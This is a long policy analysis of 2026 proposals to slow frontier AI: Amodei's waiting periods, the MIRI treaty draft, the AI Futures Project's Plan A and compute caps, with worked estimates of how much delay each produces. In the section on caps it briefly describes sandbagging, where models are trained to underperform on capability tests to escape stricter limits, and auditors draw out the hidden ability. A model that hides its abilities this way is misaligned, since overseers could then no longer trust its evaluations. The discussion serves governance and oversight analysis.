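Under the last principle, the authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, so that regulators wouldn't need to judge whether each safeguard is good enough.

A company that never met the standard would be blocked from training its next model indefinitely, so Amodei's outline contains a conditional halt for individual companies. The MIRI draft differs mainly in its default. The outline lets a company train larger models unless officials find a reason to stop it, whereas the draft forbids this unless officials make an exception. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, development continues under the outline and stops under the draft.

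#### What Anthropic did meanwhile

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted the six or more weeks to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and improve its alignment, and that it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate in January. It had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continued, so the effective delay is probably much shorter than six weeks.

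Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period at the same time, as a trial of the legal one. Models that the company considers safe for internal use can still do security and safety research during those two weeks.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already familiar in the industry when Amodei used it. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter on the subject, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

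The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this helps explain the wide support. People who wanted governments to be ready could sign even if they thought it was too early to act or did not share a particular view of the dangers. We can therefore infer little from the number of signatures about how many of these employees want a delay now, or how long a delay they would accept.

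In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, write that the letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. Fist and Khan are uncertain enough to recommend only preparations that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. By the time they wrote, more than 1,300 people from across all the frontier companies in the United States had signed the letter.

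A government that waits until the danger is obvious may not have years left to work out how to count chips or check what they are being used for. Officials could use the same methods to enforce either a 90-day waiting period or the decades-long halt proposed by the MIRI researchers.

### AI 2040: a delay of ten years

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in the same month. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the new scenario a recommendation and "not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both dates are the authors' judgments, so the ten-year delay is only as reliable as their forecast of the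 race.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the main stages of the plan.

| Period | What governments allow | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | No new models; companies keep running existing ones | The United States and China make a deal |
| By 2030 | Development under joint rules | Most of the world's countries join a consortium |
| 2030–2035 | AI up to the level of top human experts | AI takes over about 85% of human labor |
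| 2035–2039 | The same ceiling | Researchers perfect ways to train honest AI and to verify that it is safe |
| From 2040 | Superintelligence, once people have confirmed that it is safe | AI systems help to check each new generation |

Semafor's *View* describes the opening stop as lasting a couple of years, somewhat longer than this timeline implies. A long period of slow growth follows. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants research to progress every year at a regular pace, without the sudden acceleration that automated research might bring. He and his colleagues would let capabilities rise to human-expert level because they hope such AI will help with alignment research. They also expect it to make people very rich, with the economy growing by around 100% a year in 2035. That figure is speculative, but it explains why Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he opposes growth.

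#### How the deal would hold together

The United States and China would each declare their chips and let the other audit the sites where they run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be sure that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places where it could see what they were doing, and China could be similarly sure about America's.

Frontier companies would also have to publish their research. The AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency and expects it to help dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Companies would not publish the weights of their frontier models, because anyone with the weights can easily remove the safeguards, and a secret project could use the models to speed up its own research.

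AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes an unusual safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centers in Canada, where American forces could quickly seize them, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its exposed chips before its rival could take them. Neither could then leave the agreement and immediately race ahead with all the computing power it had built up in the meantime. It is doubtful that a government would agree to put some of its most valuable assets within reach of its main rival.

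#### Why the authors don't simply stop

The AI Futures Project calls a full halt Plan S. Its members prefer Plan A mainly because they doubt that any treaty will last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after about thirty years, and the group thinks that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Companies would then resume the race, perhaps in worse conditions. A long halt would also give secret projects more time to succeed. If the agreement will probably fail in the 2040s anyway, the group would prefer that the world build superintelligence under supervision before then.

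The argument depends on two uncertain judgments. If a halt could last for many decades, or if expert-level AI turned out to be more dangerous than helpful to alignment research, Plan S would be the better choice. The authors concede this. In a discussion with readers, one of them, speaking for the AI Futures Project, said that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

A commenter in the same discussion objected that Plan A doesn't stop researchers from sharing ideas. Someone might discover a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and because all research would be public, everyone would learn of it. The commenter wanted secrecy rules like those for nuclear weapons. Someone replied that Plan A does include efforts to slow progress in algorithms, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is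 safe. Another participant, who had worked on the scenario for months, preferred to heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He thought this alone could often produce a delay of 15 to 30 years.

#### Between a short delay and an indefinite halt

Plan A has features of both kinds of proposal. Like the MIRI researchers' proposal, it calls for a deal between the United States and China, declared chips, mutual inspection and an early stop to the training of new models. Like Amodei's, it would let development continue under supervision and assumes that people will eventually build superintelligence. But its delay is five to ten times as long as the one Amodei asks for.

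Plan A would delay superintelligence by just under ten years, the threshold in Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause. But Barnett had in mind AI that automates nearly all human intellectual labor. Without a deal, the authors expect such systems around 2030, about two months before superintelligence. Under Plan A they arrive by 2035, so the plan delays AI that can do most people's jobs by at most around five years. Someone worried mainly about unemployment would therefore gain much less time from it than someone worried about extinction.

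In the scenario, governments lift the ceiling once they have confirmed that AI is safe, and alignment research succeeds in time for them to do so in 2040. That year isn't a legal deadline, so if the research didn't succeed by then, governments would have to choose between extending the ceiling and accepting the risk, and the plan would start to resemble a conditional halt.

### Plan B: if China refuses

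The AI Futures Project recommends Plan B if China will not agree to any of this. Lifland says the United States should first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, either along the lines of Plan A or through a full halt, for which he cites the MIRI draft. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. They would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government tried to slow China down.

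Lifland and Amodei both want a bounded delay, but Lifland's first request is stricter. Like Sanders and Casar, he would have the United States stop before it knew whether China would follow. Amodei wants American companies to slow down without stopping, and he wants coordination and export controls to protect their lead in the meantime.

The length of the delay under Plan B would depend on the American lead over China, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months. A four-month pause for negotiations would use up most of that lead before Plan B began, unless China stopped too or American measures held it back. Companies would also need a good estimate of China's progress to know how slowly they could safely go. If they believed China was closer than it was, they would speed up unnecessarily, and Chinese companies might speed up in response.

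### Who endorsed pacing, and who stands to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter. After Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Admitting evaluators is the least demanding part of the plan, and the companies have not yet agreed on any limit on how fast they progress. The plan would also need help from the US and Chinese governments, but President Trump and Beijing both rejected it.

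Many people suspect the companies' motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the September essay was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, which took place in November, though he accepts Amodei's worries as sincere. Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day of the second essay, according to a CNBC report that Gupta cites. This shows at most that the slowdown didn't alarm investors. They may have been reacting to Claude's abilities, since Mynavi News reports that Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell the same day because Amodei had described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

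A more serious version of the charge is that pacing would protect the leading companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express applies his theory to Amodei's essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He thinks the leading companies would write the rules and keep everyone else out, because only companies with large legal teams could comply. He adds that Amodei doesn't consider who would restrain the officials with the power to block a model.

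How far this is true depends on the measure. A waiting period is likely to set back the leading company most, because it has the best model and cannot use it for research while rivals catch up. The antitrust waiver deserves more suspicion. It would let the largest companies agree on how fast to compete, and unless a public body supervised the agreement, it could easily work like a cartel. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for companies to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". They may not agree on any other terms, but their support is then weak evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices.

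Anthropic gave critics a concrete reason for distrust with a draft federal bill that it had shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked to the press in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill would override state AI safety laws without a strong enough federal standard to replace them. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the company wants any such override to be very narrow and would revise the text to clarify the states' role.

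In his November essay, Amodei said that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. They are hard to explain as self-protection, since a company with only that aim would ask for a single lenient federal standard and immunity from lawsuits.

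Amodei replies more broadly that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He counts on what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful company makes safety practices attractive and its rivals copy them. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and he considers its idea of the top woefully inadequate.

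Casar draws a different conclusion from the same essay. On the night it appeared, he wrote that "laws are better" than blog posts, and he again called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

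## What work could continue

Nearly all the proposals would let people keep using finished AI models, which is how most people use AI. 80,000 Hours adds that businesses could keep finding new uses for today's models and researchers could keep studying them. The proposals differ much more over what developers may do.

Three proposals cover most of the range. The MIRI draft is a strict halt that limits the size of each training run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, includes a compute cap for American companies. Each frontier company would have to devote minimum shares of its computing power, perhaps 70% to running models for outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The third proposal, Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days,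 is an example of pacing.

| Activity | Strict halt: Scher and colleagues | Compute cap: AI Futures Project | Pacing: Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using released models | Allowed; larger clusters need monitoring | Required, as the main use of a company's chips | Allowed |
| Building products on them | Allowed; unclear for new methods of running models | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning | Free up to 10²² FLOP, with approval up to 10²³, then banned | Allowed; unclear whether work for customers counts toward the 70% | Allowed; unclear when an upgrade starts a new waiting period |
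| Narrow scientific AI | Encouraged; large runs need approval or an exception | Allowed, within the 5% at frontier companies | Allowed |
| Training smaller models | Free up to 10²² FLOP, with approval up to 10²⁴ | Allowed, within the 5% | Allowed |
| Safety research | Exceptions for evaluations; unclear for work that also raises capability | Required, with published results | Allowed; unclear whether the newest model may assist |
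| Research on training methods | Monitored or banned if it advances general AI | Allowed, within the 5% | Allowed with older models |
| Making chips | Allowed under inspection; better designs restricted | Allowed | Allowed, with limits on exports to China |

The compute cap and the waiting period apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a university or a drug company could carry on as before under either. The MIRI draft applies to everyone, but its limits still permit much small-scale work. One example is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, usually for a particular task. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or short piece of text. A company could fine-tune a model of 100 billion parameters on nearly 17 billion tokens before it reached 10²² FLOP and needed approval. A law firm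 fine-tuning a model to draft contracts in its house style would use a tiny fraction of that.

The draft's treatment of science is harder to apply. Scher and colleagues would encourage research on AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, provided it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins clearly qualifies. A model that reads biology papers, proposes experiments and interprets the results is harder to classify, because the same abilities would help it do AI research. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and would need refining to exclude spellcheckers.

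Chip factories could stay open under the draft agreement if inspectors could track everything they made. Member countries could generally buy chips from one another, but sales to other countries would normally be forbidden. Since AI chips last only a few years, the factories would have steady work replacing them. Engineers could not develop more efficient chips, partly because a secret data center that used less electricity would be easier to hide.

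### What a threshold of 10²⁵ operations catches

GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the reported threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause. The pause would therefore cover models of that scale, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had counted over 30 of them by June 2025. The threshold is well below the frontier of 2026.

Large companies can reach 10²⁵ operations quickly. On the optimistic assumptions behind the MIRI draft, one H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach that total in under 12 days, and a cluster of 100,000 in a little over one day.

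A company could still train a new model as good as GPT-4 during the pause. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, such a model would need about 7 × 10²³ operations in 2026 (2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 27). That is below even the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴, though inspectors would have to approve the run. By the same arithmetic, a training run just below 10²⁵ in 2026 would match one of about 2.7 × 10²⁶ with 2023 methods, more than 13 times the compute used to train GPT-4. These figures assume that an average trend held steady for three years, so the true ones could be much higher or lower, but they suggest that companies could train new models considerably better than GPT-4 during the pause.

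U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to set up a federal testing program, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, well above GPT-4's total. Both bills refer to advanced AI systems, but a model could count as advanced under one and reach only a fifth of the other's threshold.

The best-known chatbots of 2026 probably run on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Sanders–Casar freeze on changes would apply to them. People could keep using these chatbots, but customers might be unable to fine-tune their own versions. Developers could presumably connect a frozen model to a search engine to keep its answers current, since this wouldn't change the model itself.

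The department that Sanders and Casar propose would need an exception to this freeze to have companies train dangerous capabilities out of their models. The MIRI draft is much stricter about new models but more lenient about further training of existing ones. It allows up to 10²³ operations, which may be enough to fix many faults.

### Where the line is hard to hold

A compute threshold works best if a model changes little after its main training. But developers keep improving models for months afterward, and some of the improvements that need the least compute come late. MIRI's separate limit on further training addresses this, but a developer could split one big upgrade into ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each below the limit. Inspectors would have to add up the compute from successive runs on the same model. Scher and colleagues also worry that new methods could achieve much more with a small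 amount of fine-tuning.

Engineers can also get more out of a model without changing it, by writing software that lets it run programs, check its own answers or divide a task among many copies. The MIRI draft is ambiguous about whether this work would be allowed. Its list of regulated methods leaves out anything that doesn't alter the trained model, such as prompting (giving it better instructions), but its ban on research covers better algorithms for inference (running the trained model). A programmer who built an improved coding agent on an old model might be doing ordinary product development or forbidden research, depending on which provision an official applied.

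This gap has become more important since companies began to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and can give better answers if they have more computing power while running. Scher and colleagues regard these models as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on huge training runs. A limit on training also does not restrict how many copies of a finished model a company may connect, and the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents acting together.

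A cap on all computing power for research closes part of this gap because it also covers a company's own agents. In its strictest form, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their working chips to serve outside customers, so they could not run experiments or use agents to develop the next model. Even so, human engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might generate and store large amounts of training data before the pause began.

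Frontier companies could also get outsiders to do the forbidden work. A company could sell computing time to another firm, which would use the company's model to produce and grade practice problems and then sell them back as training data. All of this would officially count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do. Training-compute thresholds have a similar weakness, because a developer can distill a large model into a small one, and the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one.

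#### Safety research that also raises capability

Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability similarly, and doubts that a regulator could separate them, because the company will always know more about the work than the regulator. A rule that exempted safety research would therefore give companies a reason to call as much of their research "safety" as they can.

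The group would require companies to publish the research they do with their safety allowance. A company that used the allowance to improve its models would then pay for all the computing power and share the results with every competitor. This removes most of the incentive to cheat, and auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work.

However, a company that must reveal its code may keep its best models and methods out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less applicable to the systems people worry about. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's design, and ask auditors for further exceptions. It would also begin with a requirement of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement was producing safety results. Alternatively,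 safety research could stay private while auditors estimated how much a company gained from it, but this would require much of the difficult judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

Pacing rules instead require judging when a model is helping with AI research. As an alternative to its cap, the AI Futures Project proposes a waiting period stricter than Amodei's. Companies could not use a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. The public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, which would reverse the usual order. But auditors would have to classify thousands of small tasks. Using the newest model to fix a program that filters training data would clearly break the rule, while using it to fix the company's payroll software would be allowed. Work on a general-purpose tool for organizing data would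 be harder to classify. The group thinks auditors could manage this after some trial and error. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them.

### Unused value in today's models

If people have used only a small part of what today's models can do, they would lose fairly little at first from a halt to work on better ones. 80,000 Hours thinks today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. A columnist at Semafor argues that they could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately, though this would require more data centers. Sanders's data-center moratorium would thus limit some of the benefits of existing AI, even though it would leave every existing model available.

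The evidence for these opinions is thin. Maya Mikhailov, who heads Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most enterprise customers don't use the most advanced models. She expects businesses to keep adopting AI even if no newer models appear. Her claim is plausible, since large organizations often take years to change how they work, but it is one executive's impression. PYMNTS also cites Ramp's AI Index, which found that the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of the model companies' enterprise revenue. This suggests that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. But the few that spend so much may also have the most use for stronger models, and they would notice a halt first.

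Firms may also make little use of AI for different reasons. Some have yet to reorganize their work around tools that are already good enough, and they would lose little from a halt. Others may have tried AI and found that it made too many mistakes. They would need better models before they could benefit. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI can't distinguish between the two groups.

Harmful uses would also continue. Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, told PYMNTS that AI agents can already file an insurance claim, forge the paperwork and pass a voice check on the follow-up call with no human involved. He sees new capabilities turn up in attacks on bank call centers roughly three to six months after companies release them. Criminals would keep these tools during a halt, but banks would have time to catch up with the fraud that is possible now.

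#### Benefits that need stronger models

The argument that existing models still have unused value is weakest in medicine and science. A company that wants summaries of its contracts needs a reliable model and may gain little from a more intelligent one. But a team looking for an Alzheimer's treatment may be stuck on a problem that no person or current model can solve, and running more copies of that model won't necessarily help. One discovery could also benefit millions of people, so its value depends little on how many businesses use the newest models.

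Scher and colleagues hope to keep some of these benefits through narrow systems, including medical models above their general training limit. This would work well if medical progress came mainly from specialized programs, but badly if it depended on general models that could reason across a whole field and direct a long research project, which a halt is meant to prevent. Plan A avoids much of this loss because it allows AI up to the level of top human experts.

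Both arguments can be right at different times. In the first year or two of a halt, most organizations would still be learning to use existing models, and the losses would fall mainly on scientists and engineers already working at the limit of what those models can do. After ten or twenty years, organizations would probably have found most of the uses for those models, and nearly everyone would be missing something. The unused value of existing models is therefore a much better defense of a short delay than of a halt that might last decades.

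### Where the freed computing power would go

A company that cuts back on training can still use its chips. The AI Futures Project sees two main uses for them: running existing models for paying customers, and studying and managing the risks of the company's systems. The proposed minimum shares would require both.

Under the cap, a company with 100,000 H100 chips would have to use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for published safety research, leaving 5,000 to use as it liked. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those 5,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, or a single run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. The cap would let a large company keep training models that the Sanders–Casar pause would forbid, though far more slowly than before and with no chips left over for experiments. The same percentage would restrict a smaller company much more,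 because 5% of its chips might be too few to train a competitive model.

Serving customers is the easier of the two requirements to accept because it makes money. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Mikhailov told PYMNTS that the companies could make more money by selling what they already have. But a company that had used most of its chips for research would suddenly have to sell much more inference. It would probably cut its prices, which would help hospitals, schools and small businesses that find AI too expensive now. If there were still too few buyers, it would have to leave some chips idle to stay within the rules.

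Some safety research may need a lot of computing power, for example to run large experiments or to have one model constantly monitor another. The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet their safety requirement by donating computing power to nonprofits that work on AI safety. More chips don't produce more researchers, though, and suddenly raising the share of computing power used for safety to 25% could lead to a lot of hurried work. The group wants companies to try devoting 5% to 20% now, before any wider slowdown, so that they and their auditors can learn what that computing power is useful for.

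Companies could move most of these chips back to training when the restriction ended, unless governments had required hardware that can only run finished models. The AI Futures Project considers this overhang more dangerous under a long international agreement than under domestic rules.

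## How much delay each measure produces

How long a restriction delays a capability depends on what developers lose while it is in force. Researchers who can't use the newest model still have the previous one, and companies that can't train larger models can look for ways to get more out of the computing power they have.

### One waiting period, step by step

Suppose a company's current model helps its staff do two days' worth of research every calendar day, where a day's worth is what they could do without AI. The company trains a new model that would raise this to two and a half, but it has to wait 60 days before using that model for research. In that time, the staff do 120 days' worth of research with the old model, instead of the 150 they would have done with the new one. Making up the missing 30 takes 12 calendar days with the new model, so the 60-day wait delays later progress by 12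 days.

The delay from a waiting period is W × (1 − s₁/s₂), where W is the length of the wait, s₁ is the speed of research with the old model and s₂ is the speed with the new one. The result depends heavily on the difference between the two speeds. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would cause a 30-day delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, think the difference is small, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

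In this calculation, a single wait causes a delay no longer than the wait itself, but every new frontier model has to go through one, and the delays add up. Ten waits like the one in the example would postpone superintelligence by 120 days, so a 60-day rule can delay it by more than 60 days.

The formula stops working if AI research becomes so fast that a new generation takes less time than the wait. A company that produced a better model every 20 days would have trained three more by the time it could use the first, so its researchers would always be using a model about three generations behind its newest. A waiting period has its largest effect in that situation. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can also accept the rule, which would delay research very little if they are right.

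### The modeled effect of waiting periods

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts how fast AI will progress as it takes over more of AI research. Lifland reports the model's median results for two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

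| Milestone | Length of each wait | Delay | Days gained per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 14 days | About 2 weeks | 1.0 |
| Full automation of AI research | 60–90 days | About 2 months | 0.7–1.0 |
| Nearly all white-collar work | 14 days | About 4 weeks | 2.0 |
| Nearly all white-collar work | 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months | 1.7–1.8 |
| Superintelligence | 14 days | 37 days | 2.6 |
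| Superintelligence | 60 days | 126 days | 2.1 |

The last column is simple division, pairing the 3.5 months with the 60-day wait and the 5 months with the 90-day wait. Later milestones are delayed more, probably because more generations of models come before them and each generation speeds up research more than the last.

Lifland's estimates generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement and takes effect in January 2027. Congress is very unlikely to pass such a law by then. Lifland also warns that the medians come from wide distributions, so the true delay could be far from any of them. Gould and Bostock used the same project's model, so the rough agreement between their result and his isn't independent confirmation.

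Any forecast of delay also depends on how fast AI would have progressed without the rule, and opinions about that changed during the autumn of 2026. METR studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research. The AI Futures Project then shortened its timelines. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of that change but, unlike the project, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If he is right, there is more time to pass a law before it is needed, but if the project is right, a law that took two years to pass could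 come after the generations of models it was meant to slow.

For a 14-day wait, the modeled delay to superintelligence is less than half of Häggström's simple total of 84 days.

#### How long a wait would gain two years

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not deliver the extra year or two he hopes for, and their figures suggest that gaining even one year would require a wait of more than 60 days. A 14-day wait gains 37 days, or about 2.6 for each day of waiting. A 60-day wait gains 126 days, or 2.1 for each day of waiting. The return falls as the wait gets longer, since the additional 46 days gain only 89, or about 1.9 each.

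At 2.1 days of delay gained per day of waiting, a two-year delay (730 days) would require waiting about 350 days after every new model. At the lower rate of 1.9 for each day beyond the first 60, it would require about 370 days, and more if the return kept falling. A one-year delay would require waiting roughly 175 to 185 days. The 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's initial range would gain about six months.

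These figures extend a line through only two points, and the longest wait is six times the longest that Gould and Bostock report. With a wait of nearly a year, companies would have a much stronger reason to evade the rule by splitting up their advances. But a wait that long might also slow the cycle of self-improvement enough to raise the return again.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait would produce about a year and a half of delay on the same trend. The project expects the wait to allow faster progress at first than limits on research compute would, but slower progress once AI becomes very capable.

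#### Postponing a single training run

Postponing pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the postponement. Lifland's median estimate for Anthropic's six-week postponement is a delay of 2 to 3 days, or half a day or less per week, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The likely explanation is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. When the large run began, its researchers could use what they had learned to recover most of the lost time. The effect would be larger if research stopped too, or if the company postponed every run by six weeks instead of just one.

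### Caps on research compute

A compute cap slows a company's human researchers as well as its AI agents, since both need chips to run experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move chips away from work that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts this work from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

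Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would produce about a year's delay in the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They call the estimate rough. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI treaty.

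A company that loses more than three quarters of its research compute is estimated to fall only a year behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers part of the explanation: each step up in capability needs several times as much compute as the last, so losing a large share of compute sets a company back fewer steps than one might expect. Suppose that developers normally use five times as much training compute each year and that better methods make each unit of it three times as productive. Together these have the same effect as multiplying compute by 15 each year. A cut from 64% to 15% divides research compute by about 4.3, which ordinary growth would make up in a little over six months. The rest of the estimated year presumably comes from slower research, since the company can run fewer experiments and agents.

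A percentage cap also allows more research as companies acquire more chips. Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian news report, reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. A company with 100,000 chips might use 64,000 for research before a 15% cap and 15,000 afterward. If its number of chips grew at the world rate, it would have about 445,000 after 15 months and could use nearly 67,000 for research. It would then be doing as much research as before the cap, though far less than without one.

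Regulators could respond by lowering the percentage. The AI Futures Project wants them to measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the required shares accordingly. They could use a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests to avoid a stricter cap. The project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

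The effective cap may also be looser than the official one. When the project modeled its proposal to leave 5% of compute for capability research, it assumed that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% would, making the effective cap 10%. The project also concedes that a constant percentage cap produces most of its delay at fairly low capability levels, before the dangerous part of the acceleration. A year of delay might be worth more if it came later.

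### A three-year ceiling on training

A fixed ceiling on training compute doesn't rise as companies buy chips. Suppose governments froze the largest permitted training run at its current size for three years, and assume again, for the sake of the example, that training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. Scher and colleagues cite the estimate that better methods contribute a factor of three each year.

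Without the ceiling, a year of progress is a factor of 5 × 3 = 15. Under the ceiling, only the methods improve, by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 over three years. Since 15 to the power of 1.2 is about 27, developers make about 1.2 years of normal progress in those three years. The ceiling has therefore produced a delay of about 1.8 years by the time it ends.

The ceiling produces less delay if methods improve faster. If they improved twice as fast, a yearly efficiency gain of a factor of three would become a factor of nine, because companies would make two years of gains in one. METR's finding makes this possibility worth considering, though it measured overall capability and doesn't translate directly into a yearly factor for efficiency.

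| Yearly gain from better methods | Gain over three years | Equivalent normal progress | Delay when the ceiling ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 9 times | 729 times | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The figures in the table hold only if methods improve at the same rate with or without the ceiling. That rate might fall if governments also limited experiments. If methods became two times better each year instead of three, they would improve only 8 times over the three years. That equals about 0.8 years of normal progress, so the delay would rise to 2.2 years. This longer delay is the main argument for capping all research compute instead of only the size of training runs.

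A lower ceiling on training compute would produce a longer delay. If governments set it at a fifteenth of the compute used in today's largest training run, developers would need about two and a half years of improvements in methods just to match today's models. After three years, their new models would be ahead of today's by less than three months of normal progress, a delay of about 2.8 years. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling well below the current frontier and would also restrict research on methods.

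The calculation treats better methods as a perfect substitute for more compute. Some improvements may work only in very large models, in which case the ceiling would slow progress more than calculated. The calculation also leaves out what developers can do after pretraining, such as fine-tuning or giving a model more time to reason. A company that could no longer train bigger models would put more effort into both, which would shorten the delay.

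### What happens when a cap ends

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. The position could be worse because of an overhang, since chips bought during a cap remain available afterward.

If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 3.3 times a year, it would be about 36 times as large after three years. If companies could use all of this growth on the day the ceiling ended, the largest training run would immediately become 36 times bigger, and progress that normally takes 1.3 years would arrive in one step. The effect on the delay achieved depends on which capability is being considered. The next table uses the original assumptions, with methods improving threefold each year, and ignores the time needed to complete the new training run.

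| When the capability would arrive without the ceiling | Delay if no chips pile up | Delay if chips pile up |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
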